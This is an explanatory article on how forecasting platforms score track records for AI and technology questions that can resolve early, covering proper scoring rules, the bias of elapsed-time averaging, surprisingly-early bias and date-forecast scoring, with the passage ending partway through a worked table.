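# Scoring forecasters fairly when AI and technology questions resolve at unpredictable times

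## What is a forecaster's track record, and why is it hard to score on AI questions?

On a forecasting platform, people give probabilities for the possible answers to questions that anyone will be able to check later. When the answer to a question arrives, a formula turns each probability into a score. A forecaster's track record is these scores combined over many questions. Forecasters use their records to learn where they go wrong, and everyone else uses them to decide whose probabilities to take seriously. This matters for AI because well-informed people disagree about what AI systems will do and when, and nobody can check a claim about 2040 today. People usually rely instead on forecasters' records on questions that have already resolved, meaning that somebody has settled them as Yes, No or a value.

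### How a question runs

Metaculus asks people for the probability of an outcome, unlike a prediction market, where traders buy and sell shares in it. Each question has three dates. Forecasting begins on the open date and ends on the close date, and the resolution date is when the question's writer expects an answer. While a question is open, forecasters can change their probabilities as often as they like. A person's latest probability, called their standing forecast, counts until they replace it, so someone who forecasts once and never comes back still has an active forecast a year later. The site also publishes a community prediction, a median of everyone's forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones.

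Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a question, and they follow the written criteria as literally as they reasonably can. They resolve it as Ambiguous if the facts remain unclear, and annul it if events overturn one of its assumptions. In either case, nobody gets a score. Metaculus compares the criteria to a legal contract, which is fair because two people who read them differently are in effect forecasting different events.

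### From probabilities to scores

The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is the squared difference between a forecaster's probability and the outcome, with Yes counted as 1 and No as 0. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower is better, and a person who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a monthly survey of AI experts whose yes-or-no questions the Forecasting Research Institute scores with this rule.

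The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. For the same 80% forecast it is ln 0.8 = −0.22 after a Yes and ln 0.2 = −1.61 after a No. Higher is better here, and 0 is perfect.

The log and Brier scores both reward confidence when it proves right, but they penalize extreme mistakes very differently. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* compares forecasts of 99% and 99.9%. Under the log score, the 99.9% forecast scores 0.009 higher if the event happens and 2.3 lower if it does not. Under the Brier score, the penalties for the same forecasts when wrong are 0.980 and 0.998, which barely differ because the penalty cannot exceed 1. So on a question where most forecasts are near 1%, the choice of rule largely determines how much a single surprise affects a forecaster's record.

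What the two rules share is that they are proper: forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. It is easy to invent a rule that lacks this property. Metaculus gives the example of a naive score equal to the probability placed on the correct outcome, which looks sensible until one works out what it pays. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has an 80% chance and considers reporting something else. The expected scores, worked out from that belief, are:

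| Reported probability | Naive score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.62 | 0.170 | −0.526 |
| 80% (the honest report) | 0.68 | 0.160 | −0.500 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.170 | −0.545 |
| 99% | 0.79 | 0.196 | −0.929 |

With the naive score, exaggerating always improves the expected result, and the best report is 100%. With the Brier and log scores, the honest report gives the best expected result. If a forecaster believes p and reports q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event, and the forecaster can't change it. The second term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when q equals p. The expected log score, p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), is likewise highest only when q equals p.

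Even if a scoring rule is proper, a prize based on the score can remove the incentive to forecast honestly. Murphy and colleagues note that large rewards for the top few places can push people towards more extreme forecasts than they believe, since a good average score does little for a contestant who needs to finish first.

Raw log scores are always negative, which people find confusing, so Metaculus publishes two rescaled versions. The baseline score compares a forecast with chance. On a yes-or-no question it equals 100 × (1 + log₂ of the probability given to what happened), so 50% earns 0 and certainty in the right answer earns 100. An 80% forecast earns +68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't. Because Metaculus limits forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, the worst possible score is −897.

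A forecaster's peer score on a question is their average lead in log score over everyone else who forecast on it, times 100. Suppose three people forecast 80%, 60% and 40%, and the answer is Yes. Their log scores are −0.223, −0.511 and −0.916. The first person leads the other two by an average of 0.490, so their peer score is +49.0. The second person gets +5.9 and the third gets −54.9. Peer scores on a question always add up to zero.

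Baseline and peer scores can differ widely for the same forecast. In clearthis and Caracoa's *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, a Metaculus question with a deadline of July 2025, the community prediction stood at 1% among 73 forecasters. No AI system solved one by the deadline. At any given moment, a forecast of 1% was therefore worth a baseline score of about +98.6 and a forecast of 3% about +95.6, so almost everyone scored very well. Peer scores for the same forecasts would be close to zero, since hardly anyone did better than anyone else. High baseline scores can come from easy questions. Peer scores remove most of that effect, but they depend on who else made a forecast.

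Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About 30% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 30% likely should occur. Measuring calibration takes many resolved questions, and it is a weak measure of skill on its own. If 30 of 100 questions resolve Yes, a forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.21. Suppose a second forecaster gives 10% to 50 of the questions, of which five resolve Yes, and 50% to the other 50, of which 25 resolve Yes. That forecaster is just as well calibrated but gets a better (lower) score of 0.17, because the forecasts separate more likely events from less likely ones.

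### Events without a date

All of this works well for an election, because the date is set in advance, everyone learns the outcome at the same time, and no forecast can resolve early. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, distinguishes such scheduled events from those that can happen at any time, including technological milestones, natural disasters, pandemics and deaths.

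AI forecasting involves many unscheduled events, because people most want to know about breakthroughs, which don't have dates set in advance. A question about whether AI will ever do something could never resolve No, but adding a deadline makes that possible. "Will X happen by date Y?" is one of the standard forms for a Metaculus question. It also suits planners, who tend to care more about whether a capability will arrive before they are ready than about whether it will arrive at all.

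Some AI questions ask for a quantity at a stated time, such as LEAP's question about the share of American ride-hailing trips that driverless cars will provide in 2027 and in 2030. These resolve when the year's figures are published. Others ask for a date. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) lets people spread their probability over several decades; its 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035, with about a quarter of the probability before 2030. A few questions never resolve. LEAP asked its panel how AI would rank by 2040 among the great technologies of history, and told them in advance that nobody would resolve the question.

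Unlike a question about a scheduled event, a question about whether something will happen by a certain date can resolve Yes on any day but No only at the deadline. The right forecast also falls as time passes without the event. If an event has a 5% chance of occurring in each year, the chance that it occurs within ten years is about 40%. After five years without it, the chance for the remaining five is only about 23%. In this case a forecaster has to keep lowering the forecast to stay accurate, and one who stops updating will end up with a forecast that is too high, even if it was right at the start.

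### The Millennium Prize question

One LEAP question has most of these difficulties. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven major unsolved problems, the Millennium Prize Problems, and offered a million dollars for solving each. By mid-2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. LEAP asked whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics" by 31 December of 2027, of 2030 and of 2040, which makes three by-date questions about one event.

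For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 1,022 members of the public and 58 superforecasters answered a survey between 18 August and 15 September 2025. Superforecasters are people picked for their accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. Todd found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that they went on to underestimate AI progress more than AI experts did. The median expert in the survey gave 10% for 2027, 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040. The experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter at 81% or higher and another quarter at 30% or lower.

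On 8 September 2026, less than a year after the survey closed, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents reached the proof about 88 hours after the effort began. The proof shows that a smooth fluid, initially at rest and under a smooth outside force, can reach unbounded speed in a finite time. This is statement C in the official problem statement, and a computer has checked the proof. Quanta Magazine also reported it as a solution, in *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

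AI has done what the question asks about, fourteen years before the last deadline, but the question may not have resolved. The criteria require credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that AI, or humans with substantial help from AI, have found a solution. If the extent of the help is in doubt, a majority of five specialist mathematicians must agree that the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". Without credible reports, the question resolves No.

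Three days after the announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute said in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that the problem had "apparently been settled" and called its own process "deliberately unhurried". On 4 December, in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the institute still referred to "claims" about Navier–Stokes. In the same update, it welcomed the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another prize problem, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had announced on 20 November. As far as the public record shows, LEAP had not resolved its question by early December 2026.

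The delay could change how the question resolves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP report, took "solved" to mean solved under the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize rules. These require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years after publication, and general acceptance among mathematicians. A solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027, so Mayland gave a 2% chance of a qualifying solution by the 2027 deadline, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. On this reading, the 2027 question will resolve No even though the mathematics was finished more than a year before the deadline. A looser reading is also possible, because LEAP's criteria require only a credible report of a solution and don't mention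 awarding the prize, and the Clay institute could issue such a report at any time.

*Wave 2* notes that many of the panel's sceptics relied on the two-year rule, while others doubted that AI could do mathematics of this kind at all. Both sorts of sceptic could have forecast 2% for 2027. If the question resolves No, both will get the same excellent Brier score of 0.0004, even though only one of them was right about AI.

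Even if such questions were worded perfectly, track records built on them would still be distorted in three ways. First, a by-date question can resolve early only as Yes. This favours people who gave high probabilities when scores are averaged over the days a question was open, or when records are checked while similar questions are still running. Second, platforms that weight each forecast by how long it stood reward frequent updating as well as good judgement. Third, people who join a question late, when much of the uncertainty has gone, have an easier task than those who forecast on the first day, yet the same leaderboard may compare their scores directly.

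## Why does an early resolution break a simple time average?

Forecasters can revise their probabilities, so a platform has to turn a series of standing forecasts into one score. The obvious method is to score the forecast standing each day and average the results. In an example from Metaculus, a yes-or-no question runs for five days and resolves Yes. A forecaster makes no forecast on the first day, gives 40% on the second and 70% on the third, keeps 70% on the fourth, and moves to 80% on the fifth. The daily baseline scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, which average +27.

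Suppose instead that the question was planned to run for ten days and the event happened on the fifth. An elapsed-time average divides the total by the five days that passed, which still gives +27. A planned-time average divides it by the ten planned days, which gives only +13 because the five days after the resolution count as 0.

The elapsed-time average is not proper, although it looks fairer here because the forecaster was right and the other five days never took place. On a question that can resolve early in only one way, forecasters can improve their expected score, sometimes by a lot, by reporting a probability they don't believe.

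### A 10% belief and a 74% forecast

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, proved this with a small example. An event has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks. If it doesn't happen then, it never will, and the question resolves No after 52 weeks. The forecaster knows all this, so if the event hasn't happened after two weeks, they drop their forecast to 0% and leave it there. They only have to choose the probability p that they report for the first two weeks.

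If the event happens, the question has lasted two weeks and p stood the whole time, so the average Brier score is (1 − p)². If it doesn't happen, p stood for two of the 52 weeks and cost p² in each of them, while the 0% forecast cost nothing in the other 50. The average is then (2/52)p². Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives the expected score:

0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

This is lowest, and therefore best, at p = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52), which is 74%. The table gives the expected scores for four possible reports under both kinds of average.

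| Report for the first two weeks | Expected Brier score, elapsed-time average | Expected Brier score, planned-time average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (the honest report) | 0.081 | 0.003 |
| 50% | 0.034 | 0.010 |
| 74% | 0.026 | 0.019 |
| 100% | 0.035 | 0.035 |

Under the elapsed-time average, the honest forecaster does about three times as badly as one who says 74%, and even worse than one who claims to be certain. This is because the same two weeks of forecasts make up the whole score if the event happens but only one twenty-sixth of it if it doesn't. The penalty for too low a probability therefore counts 26 times as much as the penalty for too high a one.

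This can distort a track record even when nobody is gaming the system. Suppose two forecasters answer a hundred such questions, one starting each at 10% and the other sincerely starting each at 74%. If about ten of the events happen, the first forecaster is well calibrated and the second greatly overestimates how often they occur, yet the second ranks far ahead on the leaderboard.

### How large the distortion can get

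In general, if the true probability is t and the event can happen only at the end of an early window that makes up a share f of the question's planned life, the best report is t / (t + (1 − t)f). This formula divides the honest odds by f. In the example, the honest odds are 1 to 9 and f is 1/26, so the best report has odds of 26 to 9, or 74%.

As f shrinks, the best report approaches 100% for any belief above zero. Sempere and Lawsen illustrate this with someone who gives an event a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question and no chance of happening later. They mistakenly print the best report as 99.86%. Their formula gives 88%, which is still far above the forecaster's belief. For a 1% belief to produce a best report above 99%, the early window would have to be less than 1/9,800 of the question's length, or about one day in 27 years.

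Real questions can have nearly all their risk in the opening days, even if few do. Sempere and Lawsen give the example of the Cuban missile crisis. If a platform had asked at the start of the crisis whether there would be a nuclear exchange within two years, nearly all the risk would have fallen in the first fortnight, and good probabilities would have mattered more than on almost any other question. A forecaster who put the risk at 10%, all of it within the crisis's thirteen days, would have got the best expected score by reporting 86%.

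The distortion also appears when the risk is spread evenly, which is closer to how many people think about technical breakthroughs. If the event again has a 5% chance of occurring in each of ten years, a forecaster who revises once a year gets the best expected elapsed-time average by reporting 69% in the first year, 28% in the sixth and 5% in the tenth. The honest forecasts are 40%, 23% and 5%. The gap closes by the last year because an event then leaves the question's length unchanged. Giving the best-scoring reports instead of the honest ones improves the expected Brier score from 0.224 to 0.198, or about 12%. That is a modest gain on a leaderboard, but a reader who wants to know how likely the event is would see 69% in the first year, when the forecaster believes 40%.

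Switching scoring rules doesn't help, because the problem is how the days are weighted. With the log score instead of the Brier score, the best report is still t / (t + (1 − t)f). Scoring people against the crowd doesn't help either. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, subtracts the crowd's score from each forecaster's, but Sempere and Lawsen point out that no individual forecaster controls the crowd's score, so the incentive stays the same.

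An elapsed-time average becomes biased when the resolution date depends on the answer. An election on a fixed date causes no problem because the question stays open equally long whoever wins. But a question about whether a head of government will leave office by a certain date can end early only as Yes, so the probability that scores best is too high. If the question instead asks whether the same person will stay in office until that date, it can end early only as No, and the probability that scores best is too low by the same amount. Most AI questions ask whether something will be achieved, so the elapsed-time average favors people who expect achievements soon.

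### Has it changed real forecasts?

The evidence that forecasters respond to this incentive is much weaker than the mathematical argument that it exists. Sempere and Lawsen offer one case, a Good Judgment Open question on whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be prime minister of Thailand before 23 April 2021. The crowd's probability started very high and then fell. They compare it with a curve that starts at 66% and declines only because time is passing, and with Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of a change from the time since the last one. Prayut had been in office for 2,346 days, so Laplace's rule gives about a 7% chance of departure over the question's 182 days. The crowd started far above that, which is roughly what the scoring rule would encourage.

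This is weak evidence because it is a single curve, which Sempere and Lawsen chose because it fits. Protesters in Bangkok were demanding Prayut's resignation when the question opened, so the crowd may have sincerely but wrongly believed he was about to lose power. A convincing test would give the same questions to similar groups, score each group with a different kind of average, and compare their opening forecasts.

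Sempere and Lawsen suggest that people learn from their scores, and that those who happen to forecast in the way the rule favours rise to the top. They don't suppose that the forecasters were cheating. The effect could matter beyond the leaderboard, because Good Judgment recruits new superforecasters from the top 2% of its public site.

The same problem may affect a well-known result about combining forecasts. The Good Judgment Project won a tournament run by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, partly by extremizing, which means pushing the crowd's combined probability closer to 0% or 100%. A 70% might become 85%, and a 30% might become 15%. Sempere and Lawsen constructed a case where an improper rule makes extremizing look better than it is. In it, an event has a 25% chance of happening on each of four days, and they adjusted the honest forecasts by hand. The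 table adds the reports that would do best under the elapsed-time average.

| | Honest | Extremized | Best under the elapsed-time average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 68% | 75% | 84% |
| Day 2 | 58% | 65% | 68% |
| Day 3 | 44% | 35% | 48% |
| Day 4 | 25% | 20% | 25% |
| Expected Brier score, elapsed-time average | 0.193 | 0.185 | 0.178 |
| Expected Brier score, planned-time average | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.163 |

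The extremized forecasts score better than the honest ones under the elapsed-time average and worse under the planned-time average. (Sempere and Lawsen print 0.182 and 0.160 for the extremized forecasts. Recalculating gives the slightly different values here, but the order is the same.) In a second example, the event has a 60% chance of happening during the first half of the question and no chance afterwards. The elapsed-time average gives an honest 60% forecast an expected score of 0.168 and an exaggerated 75% forecast a better one of 0.150.

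The last column of the table shows, however, that the elapsed-time average doesn't always reward extremizing. The average rewards raising the probability of Yes, and extremizing raises it only when the forecast is already above 50%. On the third and fourth days, extremizing lowers the forecast and makes the expected score worse. A large share of questions about AI breakthroughs ask whether something unlikely will happen by a given date, and on those questions an improper average would make extremizing look worse than it is.

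Sempere and Lawsen guess that the effect on the published results was small. They cite Good Judgment's report that its superforecasters were 35% to 72% more accurate than any competing research team, while the distortions in their own examples are 10% or 20%. When they asked Good Judgment about the problem, the company replied that its researchers had known about it and raised it with IARPA during the tournament, but that the other participants voted against correcting it. The company added that the private platform its superforecasters use has a proper scoring rule.

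### Why the planned-time average is honest

Dividing by the question's planned length fixes this. In the two-week example, the forecaster's early error then counts for 2/52 of the score whether or not the event happens. The expected score becomes (2/52) × [0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9p²], which is lowest when p is the honest 10%.

In general, a question that can stay open for up to N days can be treated as N small questions, each with a weight of 1/N. Once the question is over, each remaining day contributes 0 whatever the forecaster does. While it is open, each day contributes 1/N times an ordinary Brier or log score for the forecast standing at that moment, and a proper rule gives the best expected score to someone who reports their actual belief given that the event hasn't happened yet. Honesty is therefore best on every day, and so for the total. Sempere and Lawsen sketch this proof and then let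 the days shrink to instants. The argument fails for the elapsed-time average because each day's weight is one divided by the number of days the question turns out to last, which nobody knows in advance and which depends on the answer.

Metaculus gives the same explanation for its own rule, and adds that some days can count more than others as long as the platform sets the weights beforehand.

Whether 0 is a neutral value for the days after a question resolves depends on the score. It is neutral for a baseline score, where it means no better than chance, and for a score relative to the crowd, where it means no better or worse than the crowd. On the raw Brier scale, however, 0 is a perfect score. Someone who says 10% in the two-week example and sees the event happen scores 0.81, but averaging in fifty weeks of zeros brings that down to 0.03, which looks excellent. Forecasters still have an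 incentive to report honestly, because they all get the same zeros, but the average is misleading when compared with scores on other questions. Filling the empty days with 0.25, the score for a 50% forecast, would avoid this and keep the rule proper.

The names for this repair can be confusing because they sound contradictory. Metaculus calls it "score truncation" because the forecaster's score stops building up on the day the question resolves. Sempere and Lawsen describe the same repair under the heading "Do not truncate the participation rate" because the share of the question that a forecaster covered should still be measured against its full planned length. Both recommend dividing by the planned number of days.

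### Which platforms use which average

Metaculus uses the planned-time average. It scores every instant between the open date and the scheduled close date, and sets the score to 0 after an early resolution. Metaculus was already addressing the problem in October 2016, when its post *New scoring system* mentioned that the new formula "fixes a concern with how early resolutions are treated".

Its current explanation uses a question about whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. Without the repair, a forecaster could predict nearly 100% at first, when the question can only resolve Yes, and lower the forecast as 2030 approaches and No becomes possible. The same page has an entry headed "Why did I get a small score when I was right?"

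Good Judgment Open, which runs on software from Cultivate Labs, has used the elapsed-time average. For each day, the platform takes the difference between a person's Brier score and that of the median forecaster. It adds up these differences and divides by the number of days on which people could forecast. Forecasting stops when a question resolves, so an early resolution means dividing by fewer days. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann set out this formula in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts* (2020), after analyzing data from tournaments they had run on the same software. Sempere and Lawsen described the same rule in 2021. These are the most recent detailed accounts, and Good Judgment may have changed the rule since then.

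The third platform began as Foretell at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It later became INFER, at the University of Maryland, and then the RAND Forecasting Initiative. RAND, an American policy research organisation, has closed the site but kept an archive of 298 scored questions and forecaster rankings. Cultivate Labs built this platform too, and the rankings use the same relative Brier score. RAND's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) explained that only a forecaster's last forecast of the day counted, but gave no rule for early resolutions.

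One score suggests that the rule never changed. Cultivate's Brier score adds up the errors on both answers, so it runs from 0 to 2 and a forecaster can trail the crowd by at most 2 points on any day. RAND lists a relative score of 1.646 on whether the United States would launch a strike against Iran before 1 August 2025, a question that ended on 21 June. With a planned-time average, a score that bad would have been possible only if at least 82% of the planned period had passed by 21 June, so the question would have had to open by mid-December 2024. With an elapsed-time average, the score would have been possible whatever the opening date. The list doesn't give the opening date, so this isn't proof.

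Foretell, INFER and the RAND initiative all asked about technology, and their rankings are now fixed. When used to find good AI forecasters, these rankings will probably somewhat overrate people who gave high early probabilities to events that then happened quickly, and somewhat underrate people who gave sensible low ones.

### What the honest rule costs

The planned-time average has a drawback that is particularly awkward for AI. The faster an event arrives, the less it counts.

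The Millennium Prize question shows the size of the effect. LEAP is a survey, so its forecasts don't accumulate a score over time, but suppose a platform had also asked whether AI would solve one of the problems by the end of 2040. Suppose the platform opened the question when the survey closed in September 2025, then accepted the Navier–Stokes proof and resolved the question Yes a year later, after about one-fifteenth of its planned life. The table gives baseline scores for four forecasts that stood for that year. Three of them, 30%, 60% and 81%, are the LEAP experts' lower quartile, median and upper quartile.

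| Forecast standing for the first year | Yes after one year, elapsed-time average | Yes after one year, planned-time average | What the first year adds if the question resolves No at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −74 | −4.9 | +3.2 |
| 60% | +26 | +1.8 | −2.1 |
| 81% | +70 | +4.6 | −9.3 |
| 95% | +93 | +6.2 | −22 |

Both averages give the numbers in the last column, because a question that runs to its deadline has equal elapsed and planned lengths. The elapsed-time average is improper because these penalties are too small relative to the rewards in the second column. Someone forecasting 95% would gain 93 points if AI solved the problem within a year and lose 22 for that year's forecast if it never did. Under the planned-time average, the gain would be 6.2 and the loss 22, which is the right ratio for a 95% forecast.

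The planned-time average rewards honest forecasts, but the rewards are tiny. The most confident person in the table foresaw one of the biggest surprises in the history of mathematics and earned 6.2 points. A 1% forecast on Metaculus' Millennium question with the July 2025 deadline was worth about 98.6 points, for correctly expecting nothing to happen. A record that adds up baseline scores would count the uneventful question about sixteen times as much as the surprise. The gap between the sceptical 30% forecast and the confident 81% forecast also shrinks, from 143 points under the elapsed-time average to less than ten under the planned-time average.

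The low weight is reasonable because the forecasters were being scored for only one of the fifteen years, and that year would have counted just as little if the question had gone the other way. But it means that a planned-time record consists mostly of questions that ran to their deadlines, which for by-date questions are mostly about events that didn't happen. Todd found that even AI experts had underestimated recent progress. If events keep happening sooner than expected, the questions that best distinguish the forecasters who anticipated them from those who didn't will have the least influence on their scores.

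A platform can reduce this drawback while still rewarding honest forecasts, because a time average stays proper as long as its weights are set in advance. It could put half the weight on the first year of a fifteen-year question. The 60% forecast would then earn 13 points and the 95% forecast 46. But each of the remaining fourteen years would carry under 4% of the weight, so forecasters would have little reason to keep their probabilities current in the 2030s, when planners might need them most.

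Asking about several deadlines works better. If LEAP's questions for 2027, 2030 and 2040 had all opened together and resolved Yes after a year, that year would have been 44% of the 2027 question's planned life, 19% of the 2030 question's and 7% of the 2040 question's. The median expert's forecasts of 10%, 20% and 60% would have earned planned-time scores of about −101, −25 and +2. Most of the penalty for being surprised comes from the nearest deadline, and the scoring rule still rewards honest reporting. The three scores all come from one event, so they are not three separate tests of judgement, but a platform that had asked only about 2040 would have recorded a score near zero.

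## What goes wrong when a record is checked before every deadline has passed?

The planned-time average gives forecasters the right incentive on each question, but it doesn't make the finished questions a fair sample of all the questions a platform asked. By-date questions can resolve early only as Yes, so someone who checks a record before the deadlines have passed will see the events that came early and none of those that are late or will never happen. Lehmann calls this surprisingly-early bias.

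### Ten questions with one deadline

Suppose a platform opens ten questions at the start of 2026. Each asks whether AI will reach a particular milestone by the end of 2030, and each milestone has a 40% chance of being reached in time, with the same risk every year. Ruth knows this and answers 40% to all ten. Ben is much too confident and answers 80%. Events go about as Ruth expects. Four milestones are reached, one each in 2026, 2027, 2028 and 2030, and the other six questions resolve No at the deadline. The table gives the average Brier score of each person's opening forecasts on the questions resolved by the end of each year.

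| Checked at the end of | Questions resolved | Share resolved Yes | Ruth (40%) | Ben (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 | 100% | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 2027 | 2 | 100% | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 2028 | 3 | 100% | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 2029 | 3 | 100% | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 2030 | 10 | 40% | 0.24 | 0.40 |

For four years, the average error of Ben, a forecaster, is a ninth of that of Ruth, another forecaster. Every question settled so far has resolved Yes, so her forecasts look far too low and his look slightly low. Then the deadline passes, six questions resolve No on the same day, and Ruth moves ahead. Neither changed a forecast, and Ruth's probabilities were correct all along.

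Counting the pending questions as No for now makes the opposite mistake. At the end of 2028, three of the ten would count as Yes, so Ruth's 40% would look too high, even though she was forecasting five years and only three have passed. The planned-time average doesn't solve the problem either. It shrinks the points Ben collects for early successes, but the record still leaves out the penalties he has built up on the pending questions.

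The bias is milder when the record also contains questions whose deadlines have passed. If Ruth had given 40% to thirty older questions and twelve had resolved Yes, her calibration on those would be perfect. Adding the three early successes would raise the share of Yes answers to 45%, and she would seem to have underestimated by five points.

### A perfect forecaster who looks too low

Lehmann tested this with a simulated forecaster who, at the start, gave each of 100,000 independent events its true probability of happening by its deadline. Each event had its own bell-shaped spread of possible dates and a randomly chosen deadline. Lehmann then measured the forecaster's calibration at ten evenly spaced moments over the simulated period. At the first nine, the events on record had happened more often than the forecaster had predicted. The forecasts matched the frequencies only at the tenth,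 when every deadline had passed.

The same thing happens in real data. Lehmann used every yes-or-no question that Metaculus had resolved by August 2024, a total of 435,259 forecasts by 12,795 people on 2,018 events. Of those events, 35 had a planned resolution date still in the future. One question asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they did in 2021. Another asked whether the United States would ban TikTok or force its sale before 2025. Lehmann treats all 35 as events that happened, since questions of this sort resolve early when the event happens.

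These 35 questions were 1.7% of the sample. Including them raised the frequency of Yes answers, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points, a statistically significant increase (p < 0.01). That hardly matters for a forecast of 50%. But if the increase were the same for small probabilities, a well-calibrated forecast of 3% would look as if it should have been 4.5%, and many forecasts about AI breakthroughs are about that low. The distortion also grows with the share of questions whose deadlines haven't passed. Lehmann's sample had few such questions, but they would make up most of a collection about what AI will do by 2030 or 2040.

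The bias can hide real calibration errors as well as create apparent ones. Ben's 80% forecasts were badly calibrated, but his record didn't show it for four years. Anyone who learned from that record, or trained a forecasting model on it, would learn to raise every probability. This bias comes from reading the record too early, since the same forecasts give the right answer once the deadlines have passed. Lehmann contrasts it with a bias in the forecasts themselves, which arises when people inflate their forecasts of early events to get their points sooner.

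People are discussing the LEAP experts' 20% forecast for 2030 now because the Navier–Stokes result came early. That forecast may have been too low, but a fair assessment of the panel would cover all its 2030 forecasts, including those about events that haven't happened and still might.

### Waiting for the deadline

Lehmann's fix is to keep a question only if its planned deadline had passed by the day of the check, regardless of how or when it resolved. Whether a question is included then no longer depends on its answer. The filter works only with the deadline in the original question, because if a database replaces it with the actual resolution date, every early Yes will pass and the bias will return. Lehmann says Metaculus already corrects for the bias in its public track record, but anyone working from a raw list of resolved questions has to apply the filter themselves.

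The filter removed only 35 questions from the Metaculus data, but elsewhere it can mean a very long wait. In 2008 the United States Geological Survey published forecasts of earthquakes in California over the next thirty years. It gave one area less than a 10% chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7, and in 2019 the Ridgecrest earthquakes struck there, reaching 7.1. The survey made many such forecasts. This one already looks like a miss, while those for areas that have had no such earthquake can't count in its favour until 2038.

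Records on AI questions would have similar gaps. With the filter, Ruth and Ben have no record until the end of 2030, and then they get ten results at once. LEAP's Millennium question for 2040 would stay out of the record until 2041, even if LEAP resolved it as Yes next week. By then, it will be of little use to know which forecasters understood AI best in 2025.

Analysts of customer data ran into the same problem earlier. In *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*, Kvamme and Borgan (2019) studied predictions of how long customers of KKBox, a music streaming service, would keep their subscriptions. The records stopped on 29 January 2017, when many customers were still subscribed. Suppose an analyst judges predictions for day 300 and drops customers who hadn't left and had joined less than 300 days before the records stopped. Kvamme and Borgan showed that the best-scoring prediction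 for recent customers is then that they are certain to leave, because only those who leave are counted. Their fix, which is Lehmann's filter applied to customers, is to count only those who joined at least 300 days before the records stopped, whether or not they left before day 300.

Scoring only the predictions whose deadlines have passed also wastes less data than it seems to. If a customer joined 200 days before the records stopped, we can't use that customer's record to test a prediction about 300 days after joining, but we can use it to test one about 100 days after. A forecasting platform could use unfinished questions in the same way if its forecasters said how their probability is spread over time.

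### Forecasting the date

Lehmann recommends asking for a probability for each year. If the Geological Survey had given these, anyone could have added up the probabilities to date and compared the total with the number of earthquakes so far. Without them, a reader has to assume the yearly figures. If the risk is the same every year, for example, a 10% chance over thirty years means about a 4% chance over the first eleven.

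A date forecast gives, for every date s, the probability F(s) that the event will have happened by then. If the yearly risk is constant, Ruth's forecasts for the end of each year from 2026 to 2030 are 10%, 18%, 26%, 34% and 40%, and Ben's are 28%, 47%, 62%, 72% and 80%. Ruth's forecasts imply an expected 1.8 of the ten milestones by the end of 2027, and Ben's imply 4.7. Two have arrived, so the count already favors Ruth three years before the deadline.

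The usual score for a date forecast is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. If the event happens at time t, the score is

CRPS(F, t) = ∫₀^∞ (F(s) − 1[t ≤ s])² ds

where 1[t ≤ s] is 1 if the event has happened by s and 0 if it hasn't. For any single date s, the squared term is just the Brier score of a by-date question with its deadline at s. The CRPS adds these up over every possible deadline. Lower is better, the rule is proper, and the result is in units of time. A forecaster who names one date with complete certainty gets a CRPS equal to the number of years by which they were wrong.

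This formula needs to know t, so it can't score an event that is still pending. The version cut off at a fixed time τ can:

CRPS_τ(F, t) = ∫₀^τ (F(s) − 1[t ≤ s])² ds

The only change is that the sum stops at the cut-off τ. By then it is known whether the event had happened by each earlier date s, so every term has a value. If the event is still pending, 1[t ≤ s] is 0 in every term, and the score is the sum of F(s)² up to τ. Forecasters are penalized for the probability they put on dates that have passed, and their forecasts for later dates don't affect the score.

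The next table applies this to Ruth and Ben. It replaces the integral with one Brier score for the end of each year, averaged over all ten questions and summed over the years so far.

| Cut-off at the end of | Milestones reached | Ruth | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 2027 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
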